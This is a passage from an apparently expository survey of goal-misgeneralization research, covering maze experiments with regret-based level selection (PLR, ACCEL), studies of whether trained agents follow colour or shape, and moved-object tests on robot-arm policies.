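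The loss is small only while moved cheese is rare. If a fraction β of later levels are distinguishing, and the habit causes a loss greater than C on each of them, the agent's average loss across all later levels is greater than βC. For the mouse in the example, tested only on moved cheese, the average loss is close to 1.

The theorem shows that training can end with the habit, but not that this is likely, because the policies within the margin also include good cheese-seekers. Inductive bias would decide which kind of policy training finds, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that they did not model it. The theorem also doesn't predict the share of moved-cheese levels at which the habit disappears, because ε is not a setting in the program and nobody knows beforehand how close PPO will get to the optimum. One could infer ε from that share, but then the theorem would fit any result.

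### Eleven training shares in three mazes

To find where real agents change over, the team wrote three small games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. Each maze is a grid of 13 by 13 squares, or 15 by 15 including the outer wall, and each square in the grid has a 25% chance of being a wall. Unlike Procgen's mazes, these have loops and open areas. The mouse starts on a random square and has 128 steps.

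In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is in the top left corner in ordinary levels and can be anywhere in distinguishing ones. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish share a random square in ordinary levels but are placed independently in distinguishing ones. Reaching either object ends the episode, and the habit is to go to the dish. Keys and Chests follows the earlier game of the same name, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones.

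The agents were trained with PPO and had no memory, like those of Langosco and colleagues, but they received the maze as a stack of grids instead of a picture. One grid marks the walls, another the mouse and another the cheese. An agent still has to learn that the cheese grid matters, but it doesn't have to recognize cheese by its shape or colour, so it is hard to attribute a preference for the corner to a failure to recognize the cheese.

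The team used eleven values of α: 0, nine values from 0.00001 to 0.1 that roughly triple each time, and 1. They trained 8 agents with different seeds at each value in the corner game, 3 in the dish game and 5 in Keys and Chests. They ran each agent for 512 steps in each of 256 distinguishing levels. This was a strict moved-object test only for the agents trained at α = 0, because all the others had met some moved cheese in training.

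Some moved-cheese levels don't penalize the habit of going to the corner. A trained mouse has had no reason to avoid cheese and will step on any that lies in its path. From a random start, the way to the corner crosses about 12 of some 125 open squares, so a corner-seeker should reach the cheese by chance in about 10% of levels. In another 7% or so, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so even a perfect agent would score only about 0.93. Nearly all moved-cheese levels still formally count as distinguishing, even when the cheese is on the way to the corner, because collecting it ends the episode and a policy rewarded only for the corner would do best to walk around it. The simpler count for a maze of 100 squares ignored this ending and treated cheese on the route as non-distinguishing.

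### Where ordinary training changed over

The standard training method, domain randomization, draws every level at random from one fixed distribution. With this method, agents in the corner game kept going to the corner until about 10% of training levels had moved cheese. The next lower value tested was 3%, so the change could lie anywhere between 3% and 10%. Keys and Chests also required about 10%, while about 1% was enough in the dish game.

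The program runs 256 games in parallel and updates the network every 128 steps, so 200 million steps of training make about 6,100 updates. If each game gets a new level for each update, an agent sees about 1.6 million levels. At α = 1%, about 16,000 of them have moved cheese, or two or three per update, and this was not enough in the corner game. At α = 0.001%, the agent sees about 16 such levels in all of training.

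A low score in moved-cheese levels could also come from an agent that plays badly, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran two checks. First, they tested the agents in ordinary levels of the corner and dish games, where the agents scored well at every training share. Second, the team rescored the same agents in the distinguishing levels as if the reward were for reaching the corner or the dish. Those scores were high where the cheese scores were low. The agents could evidently still find their way through the maze but went to the wrong destination, which makes this goal misgeneralization rather than a capability failure.

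The check is more conclusive for the dish than for the corner. A mouse can't get both the dish and the cheese, because reaching the dish ends the episode. But it could visit the corner, which doesn't end the episode, and then fetch the cheese. This would barely lower the return, because the reward shrinks by only 0.1% per step of delay, or about 2.5% for a 25-step detour. A high score in the corner game therefore means that the mouse reached the cheese, but not that it went there directly.

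The threshold may be lower in the dish game because the agent has less to change. A network that follows the dish already finds an object whose position changes from level to level, so it can follow the cheese by looking at a different grid. A mouse that goes to a fixed corner has to switch from seeking a place to seeking an object. This is a conjecture, since the games differ in other ways too.

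The team tested one influence on the dish threshold directly. In the main experiment, they gave the network six identical grids showing the dish and only one showing the cheese, to make the dish easier to learn. When they used only one dish grid, even agents trained by domain randomization became fairly resistant to the dish at small training shares. The extra grids added no information about the maze, but they made agents significantly more likely to prefer the dish. The 1% threshold therefore applies to one encoding of the game. The result also supports the suspicion of Koch and colleagues that agents learn an unintended goal more readily when the network can compute it more easily.

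### More training at the same share

The theorem suggests that longer training should help if it brings agents closer to the optimum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in the dish game by extending domain randomization from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion, with three seeds. At α = 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped preferring the dish. At lower shares, the extra training helped less and less, and even after 1.5 billion steps the agents did not match what most of the regret-based methods described below achieved in 200 million.

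Success may depend on the total amount of practice with the cheese and dish separated. Training for 200 million steps at 1% gives about 2 million steps of this practice, and training for 1.5 billion steps at 0.1% gives 1.5 million; both were enough. At 0.01%, the long training gives only 150,000, less than the 200,000 from the short training at 0.1%, which failed. The results therefore fit a rule that an agent needs one or two million steps with separated objects, however thinly they are spread. But three seeds in one game are too few to establish this, and the team did not extend the training in the corner game, where the threshold was ten times higher.

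### Why 10% here and 2% in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly reduced misses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues take this to show that 2% prevents the problem in CoinRun, and note that nobody tried smaller nonzero shares. The CoinRun threshold could therefore be well below 2%. Some of the gap may also come from different standards, since greatly reducing misses is easier than scoring high in nearly all moved-cheese levels.

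Neither the variety of examples nor accidental collection explains the gap between CoinRun and the maze. The CoinRun agents saw fewer different examples, because they trained on a fixed set of 100,000 levels, of which about 2,000 had random coins, while the maze agents at 1% met about 16,000 different moved-cheese levels. Because CoinRun agents could also collect random coins by accident, their habit failed in only about 0.8% of training levels, which makes the gap wider.

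The time taken up by failures is a better candidate. By the earlier rough estimate, episodes with a missed coin would fill about 7% of the playing time in CoinRun. In the maze program, a game seems to replay its level until the next update. If so, every level gets the same 128 steps whether the mouse succeeds or fails, and levels with moved cheese fill exactly the fraction α of the training. The comparable figure for CoinRun would then be about 7% of steps rather than 2%, which is within the 3% to 10% bracket for the corner game.

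The layouts also differ, since a mouse has to leave its route to get the cheese and a CoinRun agent hardly has to leave its route to get the coin. To separate the effect of layout from that of time, one could end CoinRun episodes soon after the agent passes the coin and see whether 2% is still enough.

In the corner game, levels with cheese placed anywhere in the maze penalize even the broader habit of going to the corner region and looking for cheese there. But when these made up 1% of training levels, the penalty was too rare for ordinary training to remove the preference for the corner.

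### Minimizing the largest regret

Domain randomization scores a policy by its average return, which a rare level barely changes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose using regret instead, which is the best return possible in a level minus the return the policy gets there. A mouse that ignores moved cheese has a regret of nearly 1 in such a level, however rare the level is. The minimax regret objective is to find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all the mixtures of levels an adversary could choose.

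The table compares three imaginary mice at α = 0.01, with each piece of cheese worth 1.

| Mouse | Regret, cheese in corner | Regret, cheese moved | Average regret in training | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect cheese-seeker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect corner-seeker | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Cheese-seeker that fails in 2% of attempts | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

By the average, the corner-seeker beats the slightly clumsy cheese-seeker. By the largest regret, it is fifty times worse.

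The second theorem, which has a short proof, shows that a policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum is also within ε of the best possible return in any new mixture of levels.

1. The agent sees the whole maze, so a single policy can do the best thing in every level. That policy has no regret anywhere, and the smallest possible value of the largest regret is therefore zero.
2. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε, whichever levels it meets.
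3. The test levels are one of the mixtures already covered, so the policy loses at most ε there too.

The training share α doesn't appear in the proof. The converse also holds, so any policy that stays within ε of the best return under every mixture of levels is within ε of the minimax regret optimum.

The guarantee is strong because the condition is demanding, and the same ε is much harder to reach in this theorem than in the first. If the mouse only has to be within 0.01 of the optimum on average, it can fail completely in one level out of 100. With a largest regret of 0.01, it can fail in no more than about 1% of attempts at any solvable maze, or arrive about ten steps late, even if the generator almost never produces that maze. The theorem describes an ideal for training to aim at, but doesn't establish whether any training method gets near it.

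Abdel Sadek and colleagues relax the condition in two ways. If the program that chooses the levels finds only approximately the worst ones, its shortfall adds to ε, so a slightly imperfect choice weakens the guarantee only slightly. They also cover agents that see only part of the level, as in CoinRun. For example, two levels could look the same from the start but have the object behind different doors. No policy can act optimally in both, so some regret is unavoidable, and the guarantee weakens by the difference between the unavoidable regret in the worst mixture and that in the test levels.

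This unavoidable regret can also stop learning. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that once an agent has reached the regret bound in all levels, the program that picks levels will only pick those where the regret can't fall any further. The agent may then have no chance to improve in levels where it could still do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement like the one in that paper could repair their guarantee for partly visible levels.

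Picking the levels with the lowest scores instead of the highest regret fails because the lowest scores occur in mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, and an agent can learn nothing from those. When the team tried it in the corner game, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable in most runs, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels from the generator. The agents trained this way performed poorly even with cheese in the corner. An unsolvable maze has zero regret because its best possible return is also zero, so a correct regret score excludes it.

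### Replaying and editing the levels that matter

Two existing methods approximate minimax regret by keeping a store of levels where the agent has high regret (4,096 levels here). Both are forms of unsupervised environment design, in which a program adapts the training levels to the agent as it learns.

The simpler method is robust prioritized level replay (PLR). On average, in two cycles out of three, it generates new levels and runs the agent in them to estimate its regret, without training on them. In the other cycles, it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their regret estimates. It keeps the levels with the highest estimates and replaces the rest with new ones. PLR can repeat a moved-cheese level many times, but only after the generator produces one.

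After each training cycle, ACCEL also copies the levels it has just used, makes twelve small random changes to each copy, and keeps the copies in which the agent has high regret. In the main experiments, the changes could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's start, but they never moved the cheese. A single moved-cheese level could therefore have many descendants, all with the cheese on the same square.

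Both methods need an estimate of regret, and the team used two. The exact one finds the shortest path to the cheese, calculates the best possible return from its length, and subtracts the agent's current average return. For a path of d steps, the best possible return is γ^(d−1), or 0.989 for 12 steps with γ = 0.999. The other estimate replaces the best possible return with the highest return any version of the agent has achieved in that level. It needs no knowledge of the game, but it can't show that a level is solvable until the agent has solved it once.

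| Game | Runs per setting | Share needed with domain randomization | Results with regret-based selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the Corner | 8 seeds, 200 million steps | About 10% | Both methods succeed at 1% with either estimate, and some go lower |
| Cheese on a Dish | 3 seeds, 200 million steps | About 1% | Succeeds at shares where domain randomization fails |
| Keys and Chests | 5 seeds, 400 million steps | About 10% | Succeeds at lower shares with exact regret, but ACCEL with estimated regret does worse than domain randomization |

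ACCEL with exact regret was the most reliable combination, performing well in all three games at every positive share, down to one level in 100,000. PLR with estimated regret was the least robust. The share of distinguishing levels in training was well above α, as the theory requires, except in the estimated-regret runs in Keys and Chests. But it fell as α fell, and each method had a share below which the habit returned in at least some of the games.

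The number of levels explains much of this. Over a full training run, PLR generates about 3 million levels. At α = 0.1%, roughly 3,000 of them have moved cheese, which could fill three quarters of the store. At α = 0.001%, only about 30 do, which could fill less than 1% of the store. ACCEL can copy the few such levels it finds to produce more of them.

All methods trained on the same number of steps, but the regret-based methods, PLR and ACCEL, had the advantage of more computation. They also ran the agent in additional levels to estimate its regret, and a run in the corner game took 80 minutes instead of 40. A fair comparison would let domain randomization train for twice as long. The long runs in the dish game address this concern, since seven and a half times the training did not close the gap at the lowest shares.

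### Success by cheese position

An average return of 0.5 could mean that an agent reaches half of the cheese positions every time, or every position half of the time. To tell these apart in the corner game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues fixed the maze layout and start, then placed the cheese on each of the 122 available squares in turn. They ran the first of the eight agents from each setting and coloured each square by the agent's average return when the cheese was there.

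Agents reached the cheese in more positions when moved-cheese levels made up a larger share of training and when the training method was more advanced. Some maps also have blind spots, squares where an agent that usually reaches the cheese fails to, so even the more advanced methods did not produce the policy that the theorem describes. Using a fixed layout avoids a problem with the earlier heat map from Turner's team, where cheese could be far from the corner only in a large maze. But each map shows only one agent in one maze, so a blind spot could come from that agent's seed, the walls around the square, or the training method. Distinguishing these causes would require maps from the other seven seeds and from more layouts.

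ACCEL's success at the smallest share, α = 0.001%, suggests that an agent may need to practise with only a few cheese positions. If each training cycle draws 256 new levels, ACCEL's generator should produce about 16 moved-cheese levels in the whole of training. The edits never move the cheese, so the agent would have learned from cheese in the corner and on about 16 other squares, yet it did well in test levels with cheese anywhere. The agent that Turner's team studied had trained with cheese on 25 squares and still often went to the corner. The important difference may be that those 25 squares were all together, while ACCEL's were scattered over the maze. This result fits one reader's 2023 prediction that scattering the 25 squares would produce a reliable cheese-seeker, although the two experiments also differ in the mouse's starting squares, the form of the input and the choice of levels.

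Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested clustering more directly by confining the moved cheese to a square region around the corner and varying the region's size up to the whole maze. Agents trained by domain randomization scored low at every size, so the overall share of moved-cheese levels was already too small for them. The regret-based methods still raised that share, in some cases enough for the agents to follow cheese outside the region.

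### Training with no moved cheese at all

When α is zero, neither PLR nor the main version of ACCEL can help. The generator never moves the cheese and the edits leave it where it is, so a corner-seeker has no regret in any level that the program can reach. To see how much the edits matter, the team tried three other versions of ACCEL.

In the first version, one of the twelve changes always resets the cheese, to a random square with probability α and to the corner otherwise. A copy of a moved-cheese level therefore nearly always reverts to an ordinary one, and this version did worse than the main one. In the second version, each change has a one in twelve chance of making the same reset, so about 35% of copies escape it. The results lay in between. The third version always moves the cheese to a random square, regardless of α. Training with it filled the store with moved-cheese levels and prevented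 the habit even at α = 0, with either estimate of regret.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, because a designer who lets the edits move the cheese has already identified its position as something to vary and could have trained on moved cheese from the start. Regret-based selection is useful when a broad generator occasionally produces levels that distinguish pursuing the cheese from going to its usual position, but nobody knows which levels those are. The method then finds them even if the designer hasn't identified the habit. The designer doesn't have to foresee the right variation, but must build a generator broad enough to include it.

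### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, a mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of level, but the order in which it collects keys and chests matters, so the program computes the exact estimate by checking 21,600 possible sequences for the best one. The other estimate uses the returns the agent has already achieved. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom achieves a high return there by chance.

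Suppose the agent opens two chests on average in an ordinary level and once opened three. Ignoring discounting, the estimated regret is 1. In a distinguishing level, the agent has opened exactly one chest every time because it spends its time on keys, so the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is 2. The program therefore keeps the ordinary level and discards the distinguishing level, which would have corrected the habit.

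This seems to have happened to ACCEL with estimated regret, which performed worse than plain domain randomization. PLR suffered less from the same bias. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's greater freedom hurt it here, because its edits took it further in the wrong direction.

This bears on their argument that the approach should keep up with more capable systems. They expect a more capable program to be better at finding or constructing rare levels with high regret, so the protection should grow with the agents' ability. ACCEL did best in the runs with exact regret, which supports this. The runs in Keys and Chests show that the ability to construct levels can make matters worse if the measure of regret doesn't improve with it. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) is devoted to the problem of estimating regret.

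### Two assumptions about the training levels

The approach assumes that someone can generate distinguishing levels and train in them. This is trivial for a maze, but for a machine in the physical world it requires a simulator or a learned world model that can produce the relevant situation. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, no method of choosing among them will help. For that case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues refer to other approaches, such as the expert help studied by Trinh and colleagues.

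It also assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. In the maze, the program rewards reaching the cheese wherever it is. In a more complicated task, designers may have written the reward with ordinary situations in mind, and it may be wrong in the unusual ones. Selecting for regret could then do harm. If a program mistakenly rewarded reaching the corner in levels with moved cheese, cheese-seeking agents would have high regret there, and training would concentrate on the levels that penalize them. Domain randomization would use the same mistaken reward, but only as often as such levels naturally occur, which is rarely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave it to future work to treat the reward in such levels as uncertain.

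Their agents that trained on levels with moved cheese did so from the start. A designer who finds a corner habit in a trained agent would have to add such levels later, and the order may matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes to seek one object and then retrained them to seek another. What the agents had learned to value in the first stage still influenced their choices after the second. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents also learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. These experiments changed the object and not its position, so they don't show how a corner habit would respond to later training. But they give a reason to suspect that a share of moved cheese that is enough from the start could be too little for an agent that already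 goes to the corner.

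## Colour, shape and random differences between training runs, 2022 to 2026

An agent that follows the cheese to every new square is not relying on position, but it could be recognizing the cheese by its colour, its shape, or a few pixels that a person would not notice. These features always appear together in training, so the agent earns the same reward whichever one it follows, just as in CoinRun it earned the same reward whether it pursued the coin or the end of the level. To find out which feature the agent uses, an experimenter has to split the features between two objects and record which one the agent reaches first. Three studies did this in mazes where the object's position was random during training.

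### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in Procgen mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in new mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 episodes, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner. If the designers had wanted it to collect lines, this would be goal misgeneralization, even though every reward in training was correct.

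The 89% figure excludes episodes where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Langosco and colleagues don't mention excluding mazes where the gem lay on the way to the line. In those mazes, an agent heading for the line would touch the gem first, so the figure may slightly overstate the preference for the gem.

When Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) reran the experiment in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, they found a larger problem, which was that the agent often could not see the objects. The program draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent, which leaves each object at most a few pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. If the two disappear independently, both were visible in only about 40% of levels. Some of the agent's apparent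 preference for yellow may exist only because the gem was easier to see.

### One hundred agents that differ only in their seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze. It is always 5 by 5 squares and has no dead ends. Its objects are new lines and gems in pure colours that stay visible in the small image. A training run takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents. In most settings they trained 100 agents with different seeds and tested each in the same 1,000 new levels.

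They measured skill by average episode length, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. To estimate how often an agent reaches an object by chance, they recorded how often one heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object first. This happened in about 20% of levels, so an agent that reaches one object first 80% of the time already shows a full preference for it.

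Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, and several had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the line green, many of the same agents chose the line and others still chose the gem, mostly without any loss of skill. The agents differed only in their random seed, so the seed had determined which object each would pursue.

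Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the network receives colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line on a black background using either the red or the green grid, and training favours neither. The table shows what two idealized agents would detect if each used only one grid.

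| Objects in the test | Agent using the red grid | Agent using the green grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red line and yellow gem | Both | Only the gem |
| Green line and yellow gem | Only the gem | Both |
| Red line and green line | Only the red line | Only the green line |

To check this, they replaced the textured backgrounds with black and trained 100 new agents. The results for red and green lines looked much more alike, which suggests that the textures had made one grid more useful than the other. Given a choice between the two lines, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as expected if they used both grids. Differences in how strongly agents preferred the green line to the red one also accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line.

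Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the behaviour comes mainly from the choice of grid, but the table shows that the grid can't fully explain it. When an agent detects both objects, they are equally bright in the grid it uses, so if it reliably chooses the line, it must be responding to shape. The grid determines whether shape can have this effect. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which looks like a strong response to shape and a weaker one to colour.

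Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line against black, where only the red grid shows the object, and expected no misgeneralization. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued the line and about half the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain this. Some agents may avoid anything that shows up in the green grid, as the yellow line does. In related tests, the agents chose a red line over a green or blue one in more than 80% of levels, more often than they would if they were indifferent to the other line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may treat green and blue lines as walls.

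### Rankings of 24 objects

Brown and Young tested a much wider range of choices. Their agents learned to seek one object, or two in succession, in mazes of 8 by 8 squares where the object and the agent start on random squares. The training objects were crosses, diamonds, plus signs and rings in black, red or blue. The tests added green and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

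Brown and Young first asked whether an agent's choices fit together. Nothing in training requires this, and an agent could in principle choose A over B, B over C and C over A. They gave each object a score V, as chess federations do for players, with the probability of choosing A over B set to

1/(1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

Under this formula, odds multiply, so an agent that chooses A over B three times as often as B over A, and B over C three times as often as C over B, should choose A over C nine times as often as C over A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of these held-out pairs, excluding those where the agent's two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.

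The agents had fairly consistent rankings of objects, including ones they had never encountered. This doesn't show that they had goals in any richer sense, because a network that responded only to the number of red pixels would also produce a consistent ranking. The agents also left most objects alone. On average, an object scored below the outcome in which the agent reaches neither object within 200 steps.

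Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but this depended on which shape and colour they were trained on. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence of all the training features. The walls were also black, so agents trained on black objects relied on shape.

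Brown and Young built a model that predicts such preferences from an agent's training history. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises the goal object's value to a fixed level, and each of its features gains value in proportion to a fitted strength, with adjustments for features that the network partly confuses. The strengths are 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for the ring and the plus sign, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black.

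Suppose the fixed level is 1 and all features start at zero. The fitted numbers then imply that training on a red cross gives the cross shape a value of 0.67 and red 0.33. Training on a red diamond gives red the higher value, 0.56 against 0.44 for the diamond shape. If the red-diamond agent then trains on a red cross, that object already has a value of 0.42 because it is red, so there is less left to learn. The cross shape ends at about 0.25 instead of 0.67, and red rises to 0.75.

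The real agents behaved this way when the two objects shared a feature. Early goals also persisted when the objects had nothing in common. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. What an agent had trained on mattered more than the order of training. A version of the model that ignored the first stage predicted choices much less accurately than the full model, but a version that ignored only the order of the stages did almost as well.

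### Why one study found colour and another shape

Agents seem to follow colour in the earlier experiments and shape in Brown and Young's. How clearly the shapes were visible could explain much of the difference. In the original line-and-gem test, an object that survived the shrinking was between one and four pixels, which leaves hardly any shape to recognize. Brown and Young drew each object on 16 by 16 pixels. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) points out that a network can identify a colour from a single pixel, which is much simpler than identifying a shape.

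The choice of colours also affects the result. A yellow line appears in two grids, and the network can learn to rely on either one. When the test line is red or green, an agent that relies on the other grid can't detect it. The agent then picks the gem because it is the only object it can find, so the result is little evidence of how it would weigh colour against shape if it could detect both. Brown and Young's red and blue objects each appeared in only one grid, so their agents did not have the same arbitrary choice in training. The two teams also used different networks and shapes, and a line may have less influence than a cross.

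Research on image classifiers disagrees in a similar way. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found that every network it tested strongly preferred shape to colour, whereas *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) found that networks favoured colour when several features predicted the right answer equally well. The test images can also affect the result. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that all its networks relied more on shape when the background texture was less noticeable. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's textures and Brown and Young's black walls had comparable effects on their agents. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether such agents prefer colour or shape without specifying the objects and their surroundings.

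No one has trained many seeds of one network design on both Brown and Young's objects and yellow lines of the same size, which would settle the question for mazes. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history. They argue that having many similar histories partly makes up for this, but a surprising preference in a single agent could still come from its seed.

### What ten training runs can miss

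Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across several seeds. This is compatible with the variation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, because their first 100 agents also looked fairly similar when the line was red. The differences in what those agents had learned showed only when the line was green, so training more agents doesn't help if the test can't detect such differences.

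Some differences are also too rare to show up in a few runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which all three grids show, and tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still navigated well. Each pair was tested on 1,000 levels, so this preference can't be a fluke of the test levels. The rate of about 1 in 500 is much less certain, because one case in 512 is compatible with rates from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. They also searched the results for unusual agents, and with so many measurements, some agent was likely to stand out on at least one.

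Suppose the true rate is 1 in 500. The probability that ten training runs include no such agent is

(1 − 1/500)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98,

so a study with ten seeds would miss it about 98% of the time. Testing the same ten agents in more levels would not change this.

The same reasoning applies to moved-object tests, but the 1 in 500 figure can't be carried over because nobody has measured how often an unusual seed changes a positional habit. If ten out of ten agents follow the object, up to about 26% of training runs could still produce agents that don't, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten agents are enough to show what the training method usually produces, but not to rule out exceptions.

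An experimenter would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one agent of a kind that occurs once in 500 runs. Those runs would take 1,000 hours on a graphics processor in the simplified maze and 60,000 hours in the original maze, where each run takes 40 hours.

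## Moved targets for robot arms, fixed-layout agents and language models, 2025 to 2026

In the mazes and CoinRun levels, the layout varied during training even when the goal object's position didn't, so the agents could still get around when an experimenter moved the object. Other agents train with much less variety, and if the walls and hazards never change either, moving the object may show only that the agent can't get around anywhere else.

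In DistShift, a small room in the MiniGrid collection of test environments, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava that the agent must avoid is always in the same place. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) describes agents trained there with PPO whose policy is a decision tree instead of a neural network. A person can read the tree because it is a series of yes-or-no questions about the 3 by 3 grid of squares the agent can see.

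The agent solved the room consistently, but its tree contained little more than two rules. It kept an empty square on its left, which in this room amounts to following the wall, and it did not step into lava. It had no rule for getting round lava, and it got stuck when the researchers put the goal and the lava in random places. They report that agents with ordinary networks also got stuck.

Capability failure describes this better than goal misgeneralization, the paper's term. An agent with a competent habit of going to the top-right corner would have found its way around the moved lava, but this one got stuck on the way. Its tree is also a device in Orseau's sense, a fixed table with no goal.

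The test moved the lava as well as the goal, so we can't tell whether the agent would still have gone to the old corner if only the goal had moved. The paper gives example paths but no success rates. Even a clear result could have come from a memorized route.

The researchers then retrained the agent with random goal and lava positions. With the new tree, the agent avoids lava and walls, recognizes the goal and walks into it, and it solved the randomized rooms. Moving an object can show where an agent is heading only if the agent's training included some variety of this kind.

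### Little variety in robot data

Robot policies usually learn by imitation. A person records demonstrations, and the network learns to reproduce the movements from camera images and an instruction such as "put the spoon on the towel". Training uses no reward, but if the spoon is always in one place, the ambiguity is the same as in the maze, because the network could have learned to reach for the spoon or for that place.

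Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, measured how varied such demonstrations are. They compared the first camera images of episodes within each of 27 datasets in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recorded episodes. By their measure, these images were far less varied than those in ordinary image collections. Even a recent dataset designed to be diverse was less varied by several orders of magnitude.

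Separately recorded parts can create a misleading correlation even if each is well designed. Suppose two laboratories use different camera angles and different object positions, and each combines its own angles and positions at random. In the pooled data, the angle reveals the laboratory, and the laboratory reveals where the object is likely to be. Xing and colleagues measure this link by the normalized mutual information between angle and position, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when each determines the other. For two laboratories with nothing in common, it equals

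4/(C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies, in bits, of the angles and positions within each laboratory. If each uses a single angle and a single position, C is 0 and the link is perfect. If each uses four angles and four positions equally often, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, C is 8, and the link falls to one third. Overlap between the laboratories weakens it further, and it disappears when both use the same angles and positions equally often.

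The team demonstrated the effect on a real arm with π0, a policy that takes images and an instruction. They fine-tuned it on one instruction filmed from one viewpoint and a second instruction filmed from another. When they gave it the second instruction from the first viewpoint, it carried out the first instruction. They also designed a test in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. During training, each of two ranges of viewpoints appears with its own set of object positions, and the test swaps the two sets. They conclude from controlled experiments that low variety within each part of the training data and large differences between the parts both encourage such shortcuts.

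These tests recombine familiar viewpoints, positions and instructions, whereas a moved-object test puts the object somewhere new. The calculation also assumes that the factors are independent within each part, which is false in LIBERO's object tasks because each requested object has one fixed place in its demonstrations.

### Where the gripper first closes

LIBERO-PRO, a 2025 benchmark, adapts those tasks to test policies on moved objects. In its object tasks, it swaps the positions of the requested object and another object but leaves the instruction unchanged. For example, if the instruction asks for the alphabet soup, butter may be where the soup used to be. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six published policies on these swaps in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. The policies average 85% to 98% success on the original tasks.

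The team recorded task completion and also where the gripper first closed, to see where the arm was going. With the objects swapped, five of the six policies closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, closed it at the old position in 121 of 200 episodes and on the object in 42.

Some of those 42 episodes are not evidence of target pursuit, because in two of the five tasks the swap put the object in a place that other tasks had used in training. The arm could have gone there out of habit, which is the same problem as cheese that lies on the way to the corner. In the other three tasks, π0.5 closed on the object in 28 of 120 episodes, or 23%.

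The swaps don't show whether the familiar scene or the object's name triggers the return to the old place, because both were paired with that place in training. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it, one that was not where it had stood in its own demonstrations. The arm could then go to the usual target position for that scene, to the requested object's position in those demonstrations, or to the object itself.

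| Policy | Objects swapped: closes on requested object | Objects swapped: closes at its old place | New request: closes at the scene's usual place | New request: closes at the named object's old place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 100% | 84% | 15% |
| π0-FAST | 0% | 99.5% | 1.5% | 95.5% |
| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% | 98.5% |
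| π0.5 | 21% | 60.5% | 18% | 78.5% |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly ignored the new instruction. The three π policies went to a different place when the instruction changed, which an observer could easily mistake for understanding it. Their positional habit links each object's name to a separate destination. A mouse trained on one object in one corner could not have developed such a habit, and moving the object without also changing the instruction would not have revealed it.

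### How far the object moved

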